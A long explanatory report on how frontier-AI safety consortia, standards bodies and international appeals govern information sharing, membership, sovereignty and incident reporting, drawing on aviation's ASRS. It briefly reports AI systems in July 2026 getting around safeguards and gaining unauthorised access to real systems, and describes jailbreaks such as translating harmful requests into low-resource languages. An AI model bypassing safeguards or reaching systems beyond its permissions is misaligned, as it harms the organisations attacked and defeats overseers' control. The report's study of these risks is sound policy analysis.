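Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Rival models often have similar weaknesses, so showing the prompt to five competitors could do a lot of good. If the developer showed it to 280 organisations, that would almost be publishing it, and somebody would probably misuse it before everyone had fixed their models.

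Companies also worry about how recipients will use the information they disclose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. Each additional member makes at least one of these outcomes more likely.

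The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to deal with these fears. It covers only information about weaknesses in frontier models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or preparing for incidents. If Google tells Microsoft about a jailbreak, Microsoft can check its own models for the same flaw but can't use the information to win over Google's customers.

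Competitors that exchange information must also avoid breaking competition law. The Forum built its legal and technical arrangements partly for this reason. Its executive director has asked the government for more clarity, telling a US House subcommittee that sharing within industry depends on clear guidance about antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

Within a year, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also used the exchange to write guidance and build test data for dual-use prompts, which either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. It plans to share other tools it considers too sensitive to publish.

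CoSAI could not do any of this under its present rules. OASIS Open requires its projects to hold technical discussions on official tools that the public can see, and to keep public archives of them, so a CoSAI sponsor that discovers a jailbreak that still works has to keep it to itself or share it somewhere else.

In return, outsiders can use nearly everything CoSAI makes. Its early work, announced in OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025), included principles for AI agents and guidance for defenders. In January 2026, CoSAI (2026) released a catalogue of security problems in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The software company that built the hospital's invoice agent could read the catalogue for free and check how its agent connects to the payment service. If the Forum's members discovered a new way to fool such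 agents, the company would have to wait for a member to tell it.

So the size of a body's membership affects what members can share, but the benefit of that private sharing is harder to judge. The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at its member companies, but the public cannot see what they were. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

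The break-ins of July 2026 provide a rough test. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum and had signed the agreement, which covers models' ability to act autonomously. Hugging Face, the victim, had no seat at the Forum. According to Flores, however, Anthropic did not look at its own logs until OpenAI disclosed its incident. Perhaps nobody used the private channel to warn Anthropic, or perhaps somebody did and Anthropic did not act. Only five days passed between Hugging Face's discovery of the intrusion and OpenAI's disclosure, but that is when an exchange among developers ought to be most useful.

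The Frontier Model Forum is also likely to miss more ordinary failures. Its *Annual Report* (2025) lists four areas of work: biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems and the safety frameworks that developers publish. A hospital's loss of money to a forged invoice would probably not fit any of them. By contrast, NIST's inaugural member list (2024) included the Cleveland Clinic and the health care company Kaiser Permanente, as well as banks, which have experience with forged invoices. These members can describe what an agent's mistakes cost and how staff actually supervise it, while developers can only guess.

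There is less evidence that bodies with broad membership agree on less, though they do tend to avoid the most disputed questions. NIST's consortium prepares early versions of standards, called "zero drafts", and private standards bodies make the final decisions. Appia builds on requirements that other organisations have set, and its specifications do not decide whether a system is legal. In its charter, CoSAI (2024) excludes misinformation, bias, hateful content and the use of AI to write malware or phishing messages, so its sponsors can agree on how to prevent model theft without first agreeing on what a model may say.

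But the Forum's six members have much in common and still haven't published firmer rules. In their May 2026 brief, they call for precise definitions of a reportable incident, tied to concrete thresholds, but don't supply one. They also warn against deadlines that force companies to report before they understand what happened. SAFE's draft is far more definite on both points, but five companies wrote it, so it is little evidence of what SAFE's wider membership would accept. Members seem to find it hard to bind themselves in a group of six as well as in one of 280.

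A body can avoid some of the trade-off by forming small groups within a large one. NIST is restarting a chemical and biological security task group in its consortium, and the group's members will share ways of testing models for these dangers. One organisation can also join another. The Forum and Partnership on AI were both on NIST's 2024 list, so the Forum can share what its six members learn with a much larger audience once it is safe to do so. The Forum also intends to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

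Under SAFE's draft, a company would have to trust the analysts who read its confidential report, but not every competitor, customer and researcher who had joined. A large membership therefore need not make members much more cautious about what they report, provided the analysts can keep the reports secret.

### Cloud providers that are also developers and investors

The cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build their own models. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. A body that reserves one seat for a cloud provider and another for a developer has to decide which seat Google should take.

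The Forum doesn't have to decide, because its entry test covers companies that develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. All three companies belong. Anthropic and OpenAI are members too, so three of the six members have a financial interest in one of the others. The six are therefore less independent of one another than their number implies. Meta is the only member that neither invests in another member nor has one as an investor.

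The overlap has some advantages for a body that writes security guidance. A cloud provider with its own models understands what a developer's logs mean and can see attacks on many customers at once. Paul Vixie, a security executive at Amazon's cloud business, gave the company's statement supporting CoSAI and stressed the isolation of customers' systems and data, according to OASIS Open.

Difficulties begin when a single company has conflicting interests. Suppose someone proposes that cloud providers should check whether their customers' agents are attacking other networks. As a cloud provider, Google might object to the cost. As a developer, it might welcome a reason to look more closely at what rivals run on its machines. As an investor in Anthropic, it might not want Anthropic's agents examined too closely. Google's representative would have one vote, and the other members might not know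 which of these interests had decided it.

CoSAI's rule of one vote per organisation stops Google from voting once as a cloud provider and again as a developer, but it doesn't stop a company from voting alongside another company it has invested in. Membership lists can also count related companies separately, as NIST's 2024 list does with GitHub and its owner, Microsoft. This matters little in NIST's consortium, which has announced no members' vote, but the same list would distort an election.

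A new body could count companies under common ownership as one member and require members to declare large investments in each other. It could also exclude a member from decisions about an incident at a company it part-owns. These rules would be awkward for the Forum, where half of the members might be excluded from decisions about Anthropic or OpenAI. They would be easier to apply in a body with many members, such as SAFE, which would have enough members left to decide.

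### Makers of open-weight models

The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download and run it. Meta has released many models this way and has belonged to the Forum since May 2024. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and the French company Mistral are also prominent makers of open-weight models, but none is a member.

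The Forum has no rule against open weights, and its capability test allows for some lag behind the leaders. The safety record it requires is a bigger obstacle. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F for their safety frameworks, and Alibaba's cloud business and Z.ai a D-minus. The four Forum members it graded all received a C-minus or better, and no other company got above a D.

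A strict entry test gives companies a reason to improve and protects members from sharing secrets with a careless partner. But the companies with the weakest safety practices then receive the fewest warnings. If a jailbreak works on both Meta's and Mistral's models, Meta may learn of it from the Forum, while Mistral, which isn't a member, may not learn of it until an attacker uses it.

Forum membership may not make companies much more open. The institute also graded companies on information sharing. Among members, Anthropic received a B-plus and Meta a D-plus, while three non-members, Alibaba, Z.ai and xAI, each received a D. The Forum may have admitted some companies that already shared information well and had little effect on the rest.

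There are technical reasons for treating open-weight developers differently. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't correct flaws in the copies people have downloaded or suspend the accounts of people who misuse them, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers. Much of the Forum's work concerns threat detection and monitoring, which help less when a model runs on computers the developer doesn't control. But open-weight developers have a greater need for warnings before a release, because they can't undo it.

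Distrust between the two groups makes cooperation even harder. Meserole told Congress about adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one without permission. The new model can gain the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the company releases the weights, attackers can use those abilities freely. American developers have accused DeepSeek of adversarial distillation. They are unlikely to give their list of known weaknesses to a company they suspect of copying their models. Export control law may also prevent some of them from sharing it with a Chinese company.

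Open-weight developers are better represented in the broader bodies. The 2024 member list for NIST's consortium included Meta, Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. Open-weight developers are also forming their own groups. Mistral has joined the Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia set up so that companies could build open models together, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models*. Because its purpose is to develop models, the coalition does not replace an exchange of safety findings.

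The Forum's planned trial with non-members could help if it includes companies that make open-weight models. The Forum could limit what it shares to a warning that a certain kind of model is vulnerable to a certain attack, and a test that companies can run on their own models. This would be useful to Mistral and would reveal much less than a collection of working jailbreaks.

### Civil society groups without staff or money

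For a small organisation, the membership fee may be the smallest cost of joining. CoSAI's lowest rate, $1,300 a year, is open to non-profit trade associations, academic institutions, local governments and national agencies from developing economies. A consumer charity does not obviously fit any of these categories. If OASIS treated it like a company, the charity would pay $2,600 with fewer than ten employees and $6,300 with ten or more.

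Staff time is a much larger expense. If each of CoSAI's four workstreams takes an hour of meetings and three hours of reading a week, following one for 48 weeks takes 192 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work. A charity that followed all four would need somebody for about nineteen weeks a year, and that person would have to understand computer security well enough to argue with engineers from Google and Cisco. For a large company, this is a small part of one employee's job.

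NIST charges no fee, but its rules create a similar problem. It admits qualified organisations in the order they apply, which favours those with staff who watch for government notices. An applicant also needs relevant technical abilities, and probably a lawyer to read the research agreement. A tenants' group may know how a faulty screening program turns people away from flats, but it might not think of that as a technical ability.

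Even so, NIST has done more than the other bodies to bring such groups in. The 2024 members included the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, joined as a provisional member. Most of these organisations have professional staff, though, and the membership list does not show how often they attend.

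Partnership on AI's European committee has a similar bias towards established institutions. Its civil society members come mainly from research institutes and policy organisations that already follow AI closely. They can argue capably with OpenAI, but they are further removed from the people AI systems affect, such as a supplier whose invoice an agent has failed to pay or a patient whom a hospital's system has turned away.

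Craig Shank, Appia's executive director, said at the launch that people affected by AI decisions about loans, schools and jobs deserve criteria that "hold up to scrutiny", but none of the thirteen founders represents those people. The foundation plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, though the foundation's members had already begun drafting when it announced the plan. Nemko Digital, part of one of the founding members, expects the text they write in these first months to shape how AI is assessed for years. The advisory board can suggest changes to that text, but the companies in the working groups decide whether to make them.

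A consortium could solve part of the problem by paying small groups for their time. It could also send them drafts early, with a plain summary of what is in dispute, and let several organisations share one representative, so that a housing group and a patients' group did not each need a computer security expert. The groups themselves would have to choose their representatives, so that the sponsors could not pick only friendly critics.

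A seat is also of limited use if the body has already ruled out a group's main concern. A civil rights organisation could join CoSAI, sign the licence and persuade most of the board that biased AI systems deserved attention. The project still could not take up the issue, because its charter excludes bias and OASIS's rules let a board clarify or narrow a project's scope but not widen it.

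## What do members and states keep under their own control?

When a company joins a safety consortium, the membership agreement determines how much control it gives up, including whether it must open its records or change its products. Member sovereignty is the principle that each member keeps control of its own systems, data and legal decisions. Governments use "sovereignty" differently, to mean the authority to make law on their territory.

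The software company that built the hospital's invoice agent decides when to switch it off, who may read its logs, and whether to settle with the hospital or go to court. It can give up parts of this control by contract, and it can usually leave the consortium if it regrets doing so. A state's law applies to everyone on its territory, whether or not they agreed to it. A company that moves abroad often remains subject to that law if it keeps selling to customers in the state.

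A consortium can promise to keep members' logs private, but that promise doesn't bind a court. If an unpaid supplier sues a member software company, a judge can order the company to produce its logs. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with the right legal order can also obtain data that a US cloud provider stores in another country. Conversely, if a country's law forbids sending patients' details abroad, a hospital there can't legally send them to a foreign consortium, even if it agreed to do so when it joined.

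A government that declines a seat in a consortium loses a chance to influence the text. It keeps all of its power to legislate.

### What a consortium can ask of its members

The weakest power a consortium can have is to publish advice. After the forged invoice, it might recommend that no agent pay a new bank account until a person has called the supplier. If the software company ignores the advice, its customers remain exposed, but every other member can still use it.

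A power to receive reports requires more of members. Suppose the same forgery costs ten members money and four of them don't report it. The consortium receives six reports, which are enough for a warning. But if the four silent members all relied on the same supplier database and the other six didn't, the analysts will miss the database's role. Members have the most reason to withhold reports of the failures that look worst, so the missing reports are unlikely to resemble the ones that arrive.

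Inspection allows an outsider to compare a report with the records. The software company may report in good faith that the model misread the invoice, without realising that one of its engineers had removed the spending limit the week before. If members may refuse inspection, the consortium has only each company's own account, and its inspectors will mostly visit companies with little to hide. An inspector can meet some objections by reading the logs on the company's premises and taking away only conclusions, so the patients' details and trade secrets stay there.

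The next power is to publish findings over a member's objection. SAFE's draft would let a company correct a finding but not veto it. This power is less useful if the company also chooses which logs the reviewers see, because they may end up publishing the company's own version of events. A member could also try to avoid publication by resigning the day before, so the agreement would have to let the consortium publish findings about anything that happened during the company's membership, even after the company has left.

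Finally, a consortium could order a change, such as requiring the software company to cap every payment at $5,000 until it has repaired the agent. If the company can refuse, the faulty agent may stay in use and the hospital may keep paying forged invoices, even though other members know the cause.

There are good reasons to hesitate before granting this last power. The consortium knows little about the hospital, and a cap might delay payment for drugs the hospital urgently needs. Someone would then be responsible for the harm. The members are also often rivals, and companies that jointly order a competitor's product off the market risk a competition lawsuit.

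A member that can leave at any time can refuse any of these demands by giving up its membership. Some members would lose much more than others by leaving. A small software company that can't sell to hospitals without belonging to the consortium will put up with inspections and probably with orders. OpenAI would lose much less, so a consortium that wants it as a member has to ask for less or offer something it can't get elsewhere.

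### What a government can do in a private body

Governments can influence a consortium without running it. Each role affects the consortium's independence differently.

| Role | What the government does | Effect on the body's independence |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | Invites the companies and hosts the talks | Companies can still write the text, but the government chooses the guests and the agenda |
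| Voting member | Helps decide the text | Industry has less control, and outsiders may see the body as an arm of that government |
| Observer | Attends and comments without a vote | Members keep the decisions, though they may speak less freely in front of a regulator |
| Buyer | Requires the standard in public contracts | The government has no formal control, but members have a reason to write what a large customer wants |
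| Lawmaker | Refers to the standard in law, or overrides it | Members write with the law in mind, and their text can acquire public force |

The United States has recently preferred to convene company leaders. In September 2026, President Trump brought together several top executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A host can also change a group's direction, as NIST did when it redirected its consortium towards promoting American AI.

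Companies sometimes want government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first hoped for a standards body under federal oversight. They turned to a body without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, so the new body's independence from government was partly unplanned.

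Voting creates a problem for the government too. A regulator that voted for a testing rule will find it awkward to tell a court or its own legislature that the rule was too weak. And once one government has a vote, others will ask for one. SAFE avoided both problems by offering governments observer seats, which leave a regulator free to criticise the result.

When lawmakers write a standard into law, they have to decide whether to refer to a fixed edition or the current one. A law might require hospitals to follow "the 2026 edition" of a logging standard. If the consortium later shortens the period for keeping logs from a year to a month, hospitals must still keep them for a year until the legislature changes the law. If the law instead requires "the current edition", the consortium can change hospitals' legal duties at its next meeting without the approval of any elected official. This second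 wording keeps the law up to date, which is valuable in a fast-moving field, but it gives a private body some of the state's authority to make law.

### One country, one vote at ISO and IEC

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) give votes to countries rather than companies. Each country has one member in each organisation, which need not be a government body. China's ISO member is a state agency, while the American member, the American National Standards Institute, is a private non-profit.

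ISO and IEC run a joint committee on AI. A company that wants to influence the committee's work normally goes through its country's national body, which gathers the views of local companies, researchers and officials, sends experts to the working groups, and casts a single vote. In 2023 the committee's work led to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation should manage its AI systems.

A full draft passes if, excluding abstentions, at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If thirty participating countries vote and nobody else does, eight can block a text that the other 22 support, because eight is more than a quarter of thirty.

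Giving each country one vote protects countries, at least on paper, against rules written by a few others. American companies share one vote, which counts the same as Kenya's. But companies with large staffs can send more experts to the working groups, which write most of the wording. A country whose national body has nobody to spare for AI will mostly vote on other people's drafts, though no country has to adopt the finished standard.

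The procedure is also slow. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and by then developers will have replaced the models it was written for several times. The Joint Development Foundation, which hosts Appia, can use a faster route by submitting finished specifications to the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, after which national bodies vote on them. A specification for managing open-source software licences became an international standard this way in 2020. If Appia's members took the same route, companies would still write the text, but countries could reject it.

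### What trade law adds

International standards carry weight in domestic law largely because of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, requires member governments that regulate products to use relevant international standards as a basis for their rules. A regulation that follows such a standard and pursues a listed aim, such as safety or national security, is presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily, though another government can try to prove otherwise.

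States may depart from an international standard if following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate aim. The agreement's preamble also recognises each country's right to protect health and safety at the level it considers appropriate. A government can therefore require stricter testing than the standard provides, but must be ready to explain why the standard wasn't enough.

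In 2002, the European Union lost a World Trade Organization (WTO) case over a rule that departed from an international food standard. The rule reserved the name "sardines" for a single species common in European waters, while the standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifying word, such as the place the fish came from. Peru, which exported one of those other species, brought the complaint. The WTO's appeal judges upheld a finding that the standard would have served the EU's aims, including protecting consumers from confusion, and the EU had to change its rule.

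A consortium can't give its standard the same weight just by calling it international. In a 2012 dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's appeal judges held that an international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. The organisation behind Mexico's preferred definition admitted new parties only by invitation, so its definition didn't qualify as an international standard. A standard from the Frontier Model Forum's six companies would almost certainly fail for the same reason, while an ISO standard would have a good chance of qualifying.

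The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade has limited reach over AI because it covers goods and not services. Software inside a hospital scanner is part of a product. An AI agent that processes invoices, which the hospital rents over the internet, looks much more like a service, and the WTO's agreement on services puts less pressure on governments to follow international standards. The agreement on technical barriers also excludes technical requirements that governments write for their own purchases. So for most frontier models, trade law gives a state more freedom to ignore an international standard than it does for goods.

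### Three international appeals in the autumn of 2026

States began to ask for more common rules after the summer's break-ins by AI systems. The first appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), appeared on 21 September, signed by leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The Dutch government released it the next day with signatories from 21 countries. The signatories referred to AI systems that had got around safeguards in testing and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

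The signatories asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked members of the United Nations (UN) to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible, and call states together when models cross agreed capability thresholds. Such an institution would have more power than most consortia, but the signatories didn't ask for one that could order a developer to stop.

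Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Germany were among the signatories to the frontier AI control call published by the Dutch government. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. So the states with the most direct authority over the leading developers had not agreed to it. The signatories called the testing "mandatory" but did not specify who would compel an American or Chinese company to do it.

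President Macron of France hosted the second appeal, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November, and this time companies signed alongside governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. The list stayed open, and by the next day Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Dutch list omitted Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list.

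OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, signed Macron's Paris Call. Google and Meta did not, and neither did China or the United States, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

The developers who signed promised to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. They also promised to build in ways of shutting a model down wherever they control it, including during training and internal use, which outsiders rarely see. Their commitment to outside evaluation is much looser, since they support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice. They also agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with incident reports.

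None of these promises has a deadline. Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk either, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power. Without a date or a limit, it is hard to show that a signatory has broken a promise.

The signatories also committed to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. This lets states decide what the standards are, as a government would want. But the commitment is only as strict as each state's standards and adds nothing where a state has none.

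France, Japan and the United Kingdom stayed out of the September call but joined the Paris one, which does not require testing before release or include a plan for a new institution. They may have had diplomatic reasons, including who was hosting, but their choice fits a common pattern in which a weaker text attracts more powerful signatories.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the third appeal on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados. He asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that states could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

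Guterres had already explained in September why he thought voluntary action fell short. He said that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied pauses in development would not solve the problem, and that protecting citizens was any government's first responsibility, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The day after the Barbados summit, he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI systems must also be held accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

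The Secretary-General can't oblige anyone to negotiate, and a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. His appeal is the only one of the three with a date, but he leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor will have to hold states to that date. States would also have to decide what "oversight" means, which could range from receiving reports to inspecting developers.

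### Rules from a few countries, used everywhere

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American, and so are the three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, that body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. If it succeeds, a hospital in Nairobi may buy an AI agent that passed a test designed in California, relying on an auditor certified there. Neither the hospital nor Kenya's government would have had a say in what counted as safe.

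Other states have practical reasons to care who writes a test, because the writer decides which failures to look for and may not know which ones matter elsewhere. In 2023 researchers at Brown University found that translating harmful requests into Zulu and other languages with little training data often got them past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A test in English alone would have missed this. Guterres said in Barbados that no single model of managing AI risk suits every country, and that states need to be able to test whether systems work safely in local conditions, according to 谭 (2026), in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*.

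Another worry is that if large buyers everywhere start to demand an American certificate, a developer in Nairobi or São Paulo will have to pay for one, under rules its foreign competitors wrote. In July 2026, two civil society coalitions called for AI governance led by the Global South (the poorer countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America) in APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*.

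Defenders of voluntary standards can reply that any state may pass stricter laws. A standard that requires one test doesn't stop Kenya from requiring a second one in Swahili before a hospital can use an AI agent. The EU has passed such laws on a large scale with its AI Act. On this view, a private standard can only add to the protection people already have, and a country that dislikes the standard can replace it.

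The reply is legally sound, but its practical value depends on the country. The EU can afford specialists who understand the models, and its market is too large for most companies to give up. If a small state demanded an extra test, the developer might stop selling there, and the state's hospitals would lose the agent. The state would also need someone who could run the test and interpret the results. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at this year's high-level week of the UN General Assembly, up from three in 2017, but that many countries lack the capacity to respond. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the summit that a country unable to understand and supervise AI systems cannot protect its people.

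Participants in Barbados proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up shared regional pools of AI chips. Neighbouring states could also share a testing laboratory and adopt its requirements together. A developer that refused to have its agent tested in Swahili would then lose customers across East Africa, which would put more pressure on it than losing Kenya alone.

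## How can failures be reported without inviting punishment?

When the hospital's agent pays a forged invoice, the software company that built it may be the only organisation that knows why. Perhaps one of its engineers removed the spending limit the week before. If the company reports the cause to a safety exchange, other companies can check their own limits. But the hospital might obtain the report and use it in court, so the company's lawyers will probably advise it to say nothing.

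### When silence costs less than reporting

A company that thinks only about money will report a failure if it expects reporting to cost less than silence. Suppose the software company would spend $20,000 of staff time on a report and then face a 30% chance of losing $1 million to a lawsuit or a fine. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the failure becomes public anyway, in which case it would lose $2 million because the cover-up would drive away customers.

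A legal shield would stop the hospital and regulators from using the report. They could still act on other evidence, such as the hospital's payment records. Suppose they would succeed only 10% of the time.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report without a shield | $20,000 + 30% of $1 million | $320,000 |
| Say nothing | 10% of $2 million | $200,000 |
| Report with a shield | $20,000 + 10% of $1 million | $120,000 |

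The shield changes the company's decision from keeping quiet to reporting. The company reports if *r* + *pL* < *qM*, where *r* is the cost of making the report, *p* is the chance that reporting leads to a loss of *L*, and *q* is the chance that a hidden failure comes to light and costs *M*. A shield lowers *p*, and better detection raises *q*. If victims and cloud providers caught more than 16% of hidden failures, this company would report even without a shield.

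The company's calculation leaves out the effects on everyone else. If its warning saved nine other companies $50,000 each, they would gain $450,000 and the reporting company would get none of it. The calculation also leaves out conscience, professional habit and trust, which lead some people to report even at a loss.

### How aviation got pilots to talk

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia on the approach to Washington. Six weeks later TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* records that United shared its warning only within the company. The pilots' association AOPA says instead that United did report the incident, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, did not know what to do with the information.

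The FAA started its own reporting programme in May 1975. Linda Connell, a former director of the system that replaced it, told AOPA that the programme had received no reports after six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA, which could suspend pilots' licences, that if it wanted a reporting system, someone else had to receive the reports.

The union suggested NASA, which already studied human error in aviation and had no power over pilots. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976 and soon received about 400 reports a month. The FAA says it still pays for the system, which NASA runs. James Dow, the FAA's deputy administrator at the time, had also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported, so having NASA receive the reports may not explain the whole difference.

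Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction on 1 March and climbs 400 feet above her assigned altitude. Nobody is hurt, but she has broken a rule. She has ten days, until 11 March, to send NASA a report online or by post. If she could not have known about the mistake at first, the ten days would start when she learned of it or should have learned of it.

Two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen her report within five working days. They combine it with any other reports of the same event and may telephone her with questions. When they have finished, they send back the strip at the top of the form, which carries her name and the filing date. They then remove identifying details from their records and destroy the original report. If NASA selects the report for its public database, readers can learn what happened but not who did it.

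The FAA may also have seen the mistake on radar. Two rules protect the pilot if the FAA opens a case. The first is a federal regulation, quoted by NASA (2016), that bars the FAA from using her report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action. The FAA can still use its own radar data to find her in violation.

The second rule spares her the fine or suspension if she can use the strip to prove that she filed in time. Her mistake must have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found her in violation of aviation law in the previous five years. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and events that reveal a lack of competence. It applies only to the FAA's penalties, so an injured passenger could still sue.

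This waiver is a policy that the FAA set out in an advisory circular, so the agency could change it without going to Congress. TinyFish, the AI company that criticised SAFE's lack of immunity, wrongly describes it as statutory. Pilots have still trusted the waiver for almost fifty years, perhaps because the FAA has kept its promise throughout, but a new AI exchange would have no such record.

### What two million reports can show

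By the end of 2023, ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports, including 106,087 that year. NASA had produced 7,436 safety alerts from them, roughly one for every 278 reports. NASA sends each alert to whoever can fix the problem, since it cannot order anyone to fix it.

The fixes are often small. After one alert in 2023, a representative of Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X that crews might miss in bad weather and move it closer to the runway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, and arranged to correct them. Either flaw could have contributed to an accident.

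ASRS reports have also led to broader rules. AOPA credits them with the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from unnecessary conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight, such as take-off and landing.

The number of accidents ASRS has prevented is much harder to estimate. Flying became far safer after 1976, but airlines also introduced better warning equipment, training and monitoring of flight data in those decades. Britain set up a similar system in 1982 and Canada did in 1985, which suggests that other countries found the idea useful but also leaves fewer countries without such a system for comparison. The documented repairs are good evidence that ASRS finds hazards, but weaker evidence about its effect on the accident rate.

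The number of reports cannot show how dangerous flying is. Reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The number also rises when people become more willing to report. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, advises caution with any statistical claim based only on how often something appears in the reports.

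The waiver affects what people report. A pilot who knows she has broken a rule by mistake gains protection by filing, while a pilot who only notices a confusing sign gains nothing personally. A pilot who broke a rule deliberately gets no waiver and may stay silent. The reports are therefore likely to overrepresent honest mistakes and underrepresent deliberate violations.

An AI exchange would have the same problem. If reports of agents breaking into other companies' systems doubled in the exchange's second year, agents might have become more dangerous, companies might be running twice as many of them, or members might have become more honest. To tell these apart, analysts would need to know how many hours agents had run and to check the reports against data that did not depend on voluntary reporting, such as cloud providers' records.

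### Two shields that Congress created

The aviation waiver restrains one regulator. Congress has gone further in hospitals and computer security by limiting what courts and other authorities can do with information that organisations share.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 creates a legal privilege that keeps certain records from being demanded or used as evidence in legal proceedings. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to warn one another and the government about cyberattacks.

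| | Patient safety, 2005 | Cyber threats, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | A hospital's or doctor's analysis of errors and near misses | Technical signs of an attack and ways of blocking it |
| Who can receive it | A patient safety organisation on a federal list | Government agencies and other organisations |
| What the law prevents | Most use of the analysis in court or by regulators | Lawsuits over the sharing itself, and release under freedom of information law |
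| What remains exposed | Medical records, witnesses' testimony and, in some cases, evidence of a crime | Lawsuits over the break-in and poor security |
| When it ends | No end date | 11 December 2026, unless Congress extends it |

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose. The hospital investigates, finds that two drugs had nearly identical labels, and prepares its analysis for a patient safety organisation. The law generally keeps that analysis from the patient's lawyer, but it doesn't hide the error itself. The lawyer can still obtain the medical chart, which records the dose, and question the nurse under oath.

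In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court limited that protection, holding that the Act did not cover incident reports that state law already required hospitals to keep. A hospital could not make those reports secret by also putting them into its patient-safety system. A similar privilege for AI would probably face the same limit wherever the law required incident reports.

The 2015 Act protects a different kind of information. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, lists limits on liability related to sharing, exemptions from freedom of information requests, and safeguards for companies that share privileged material. *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, from another law firm, Hunton, also lists protections concerning how regulators use the information.

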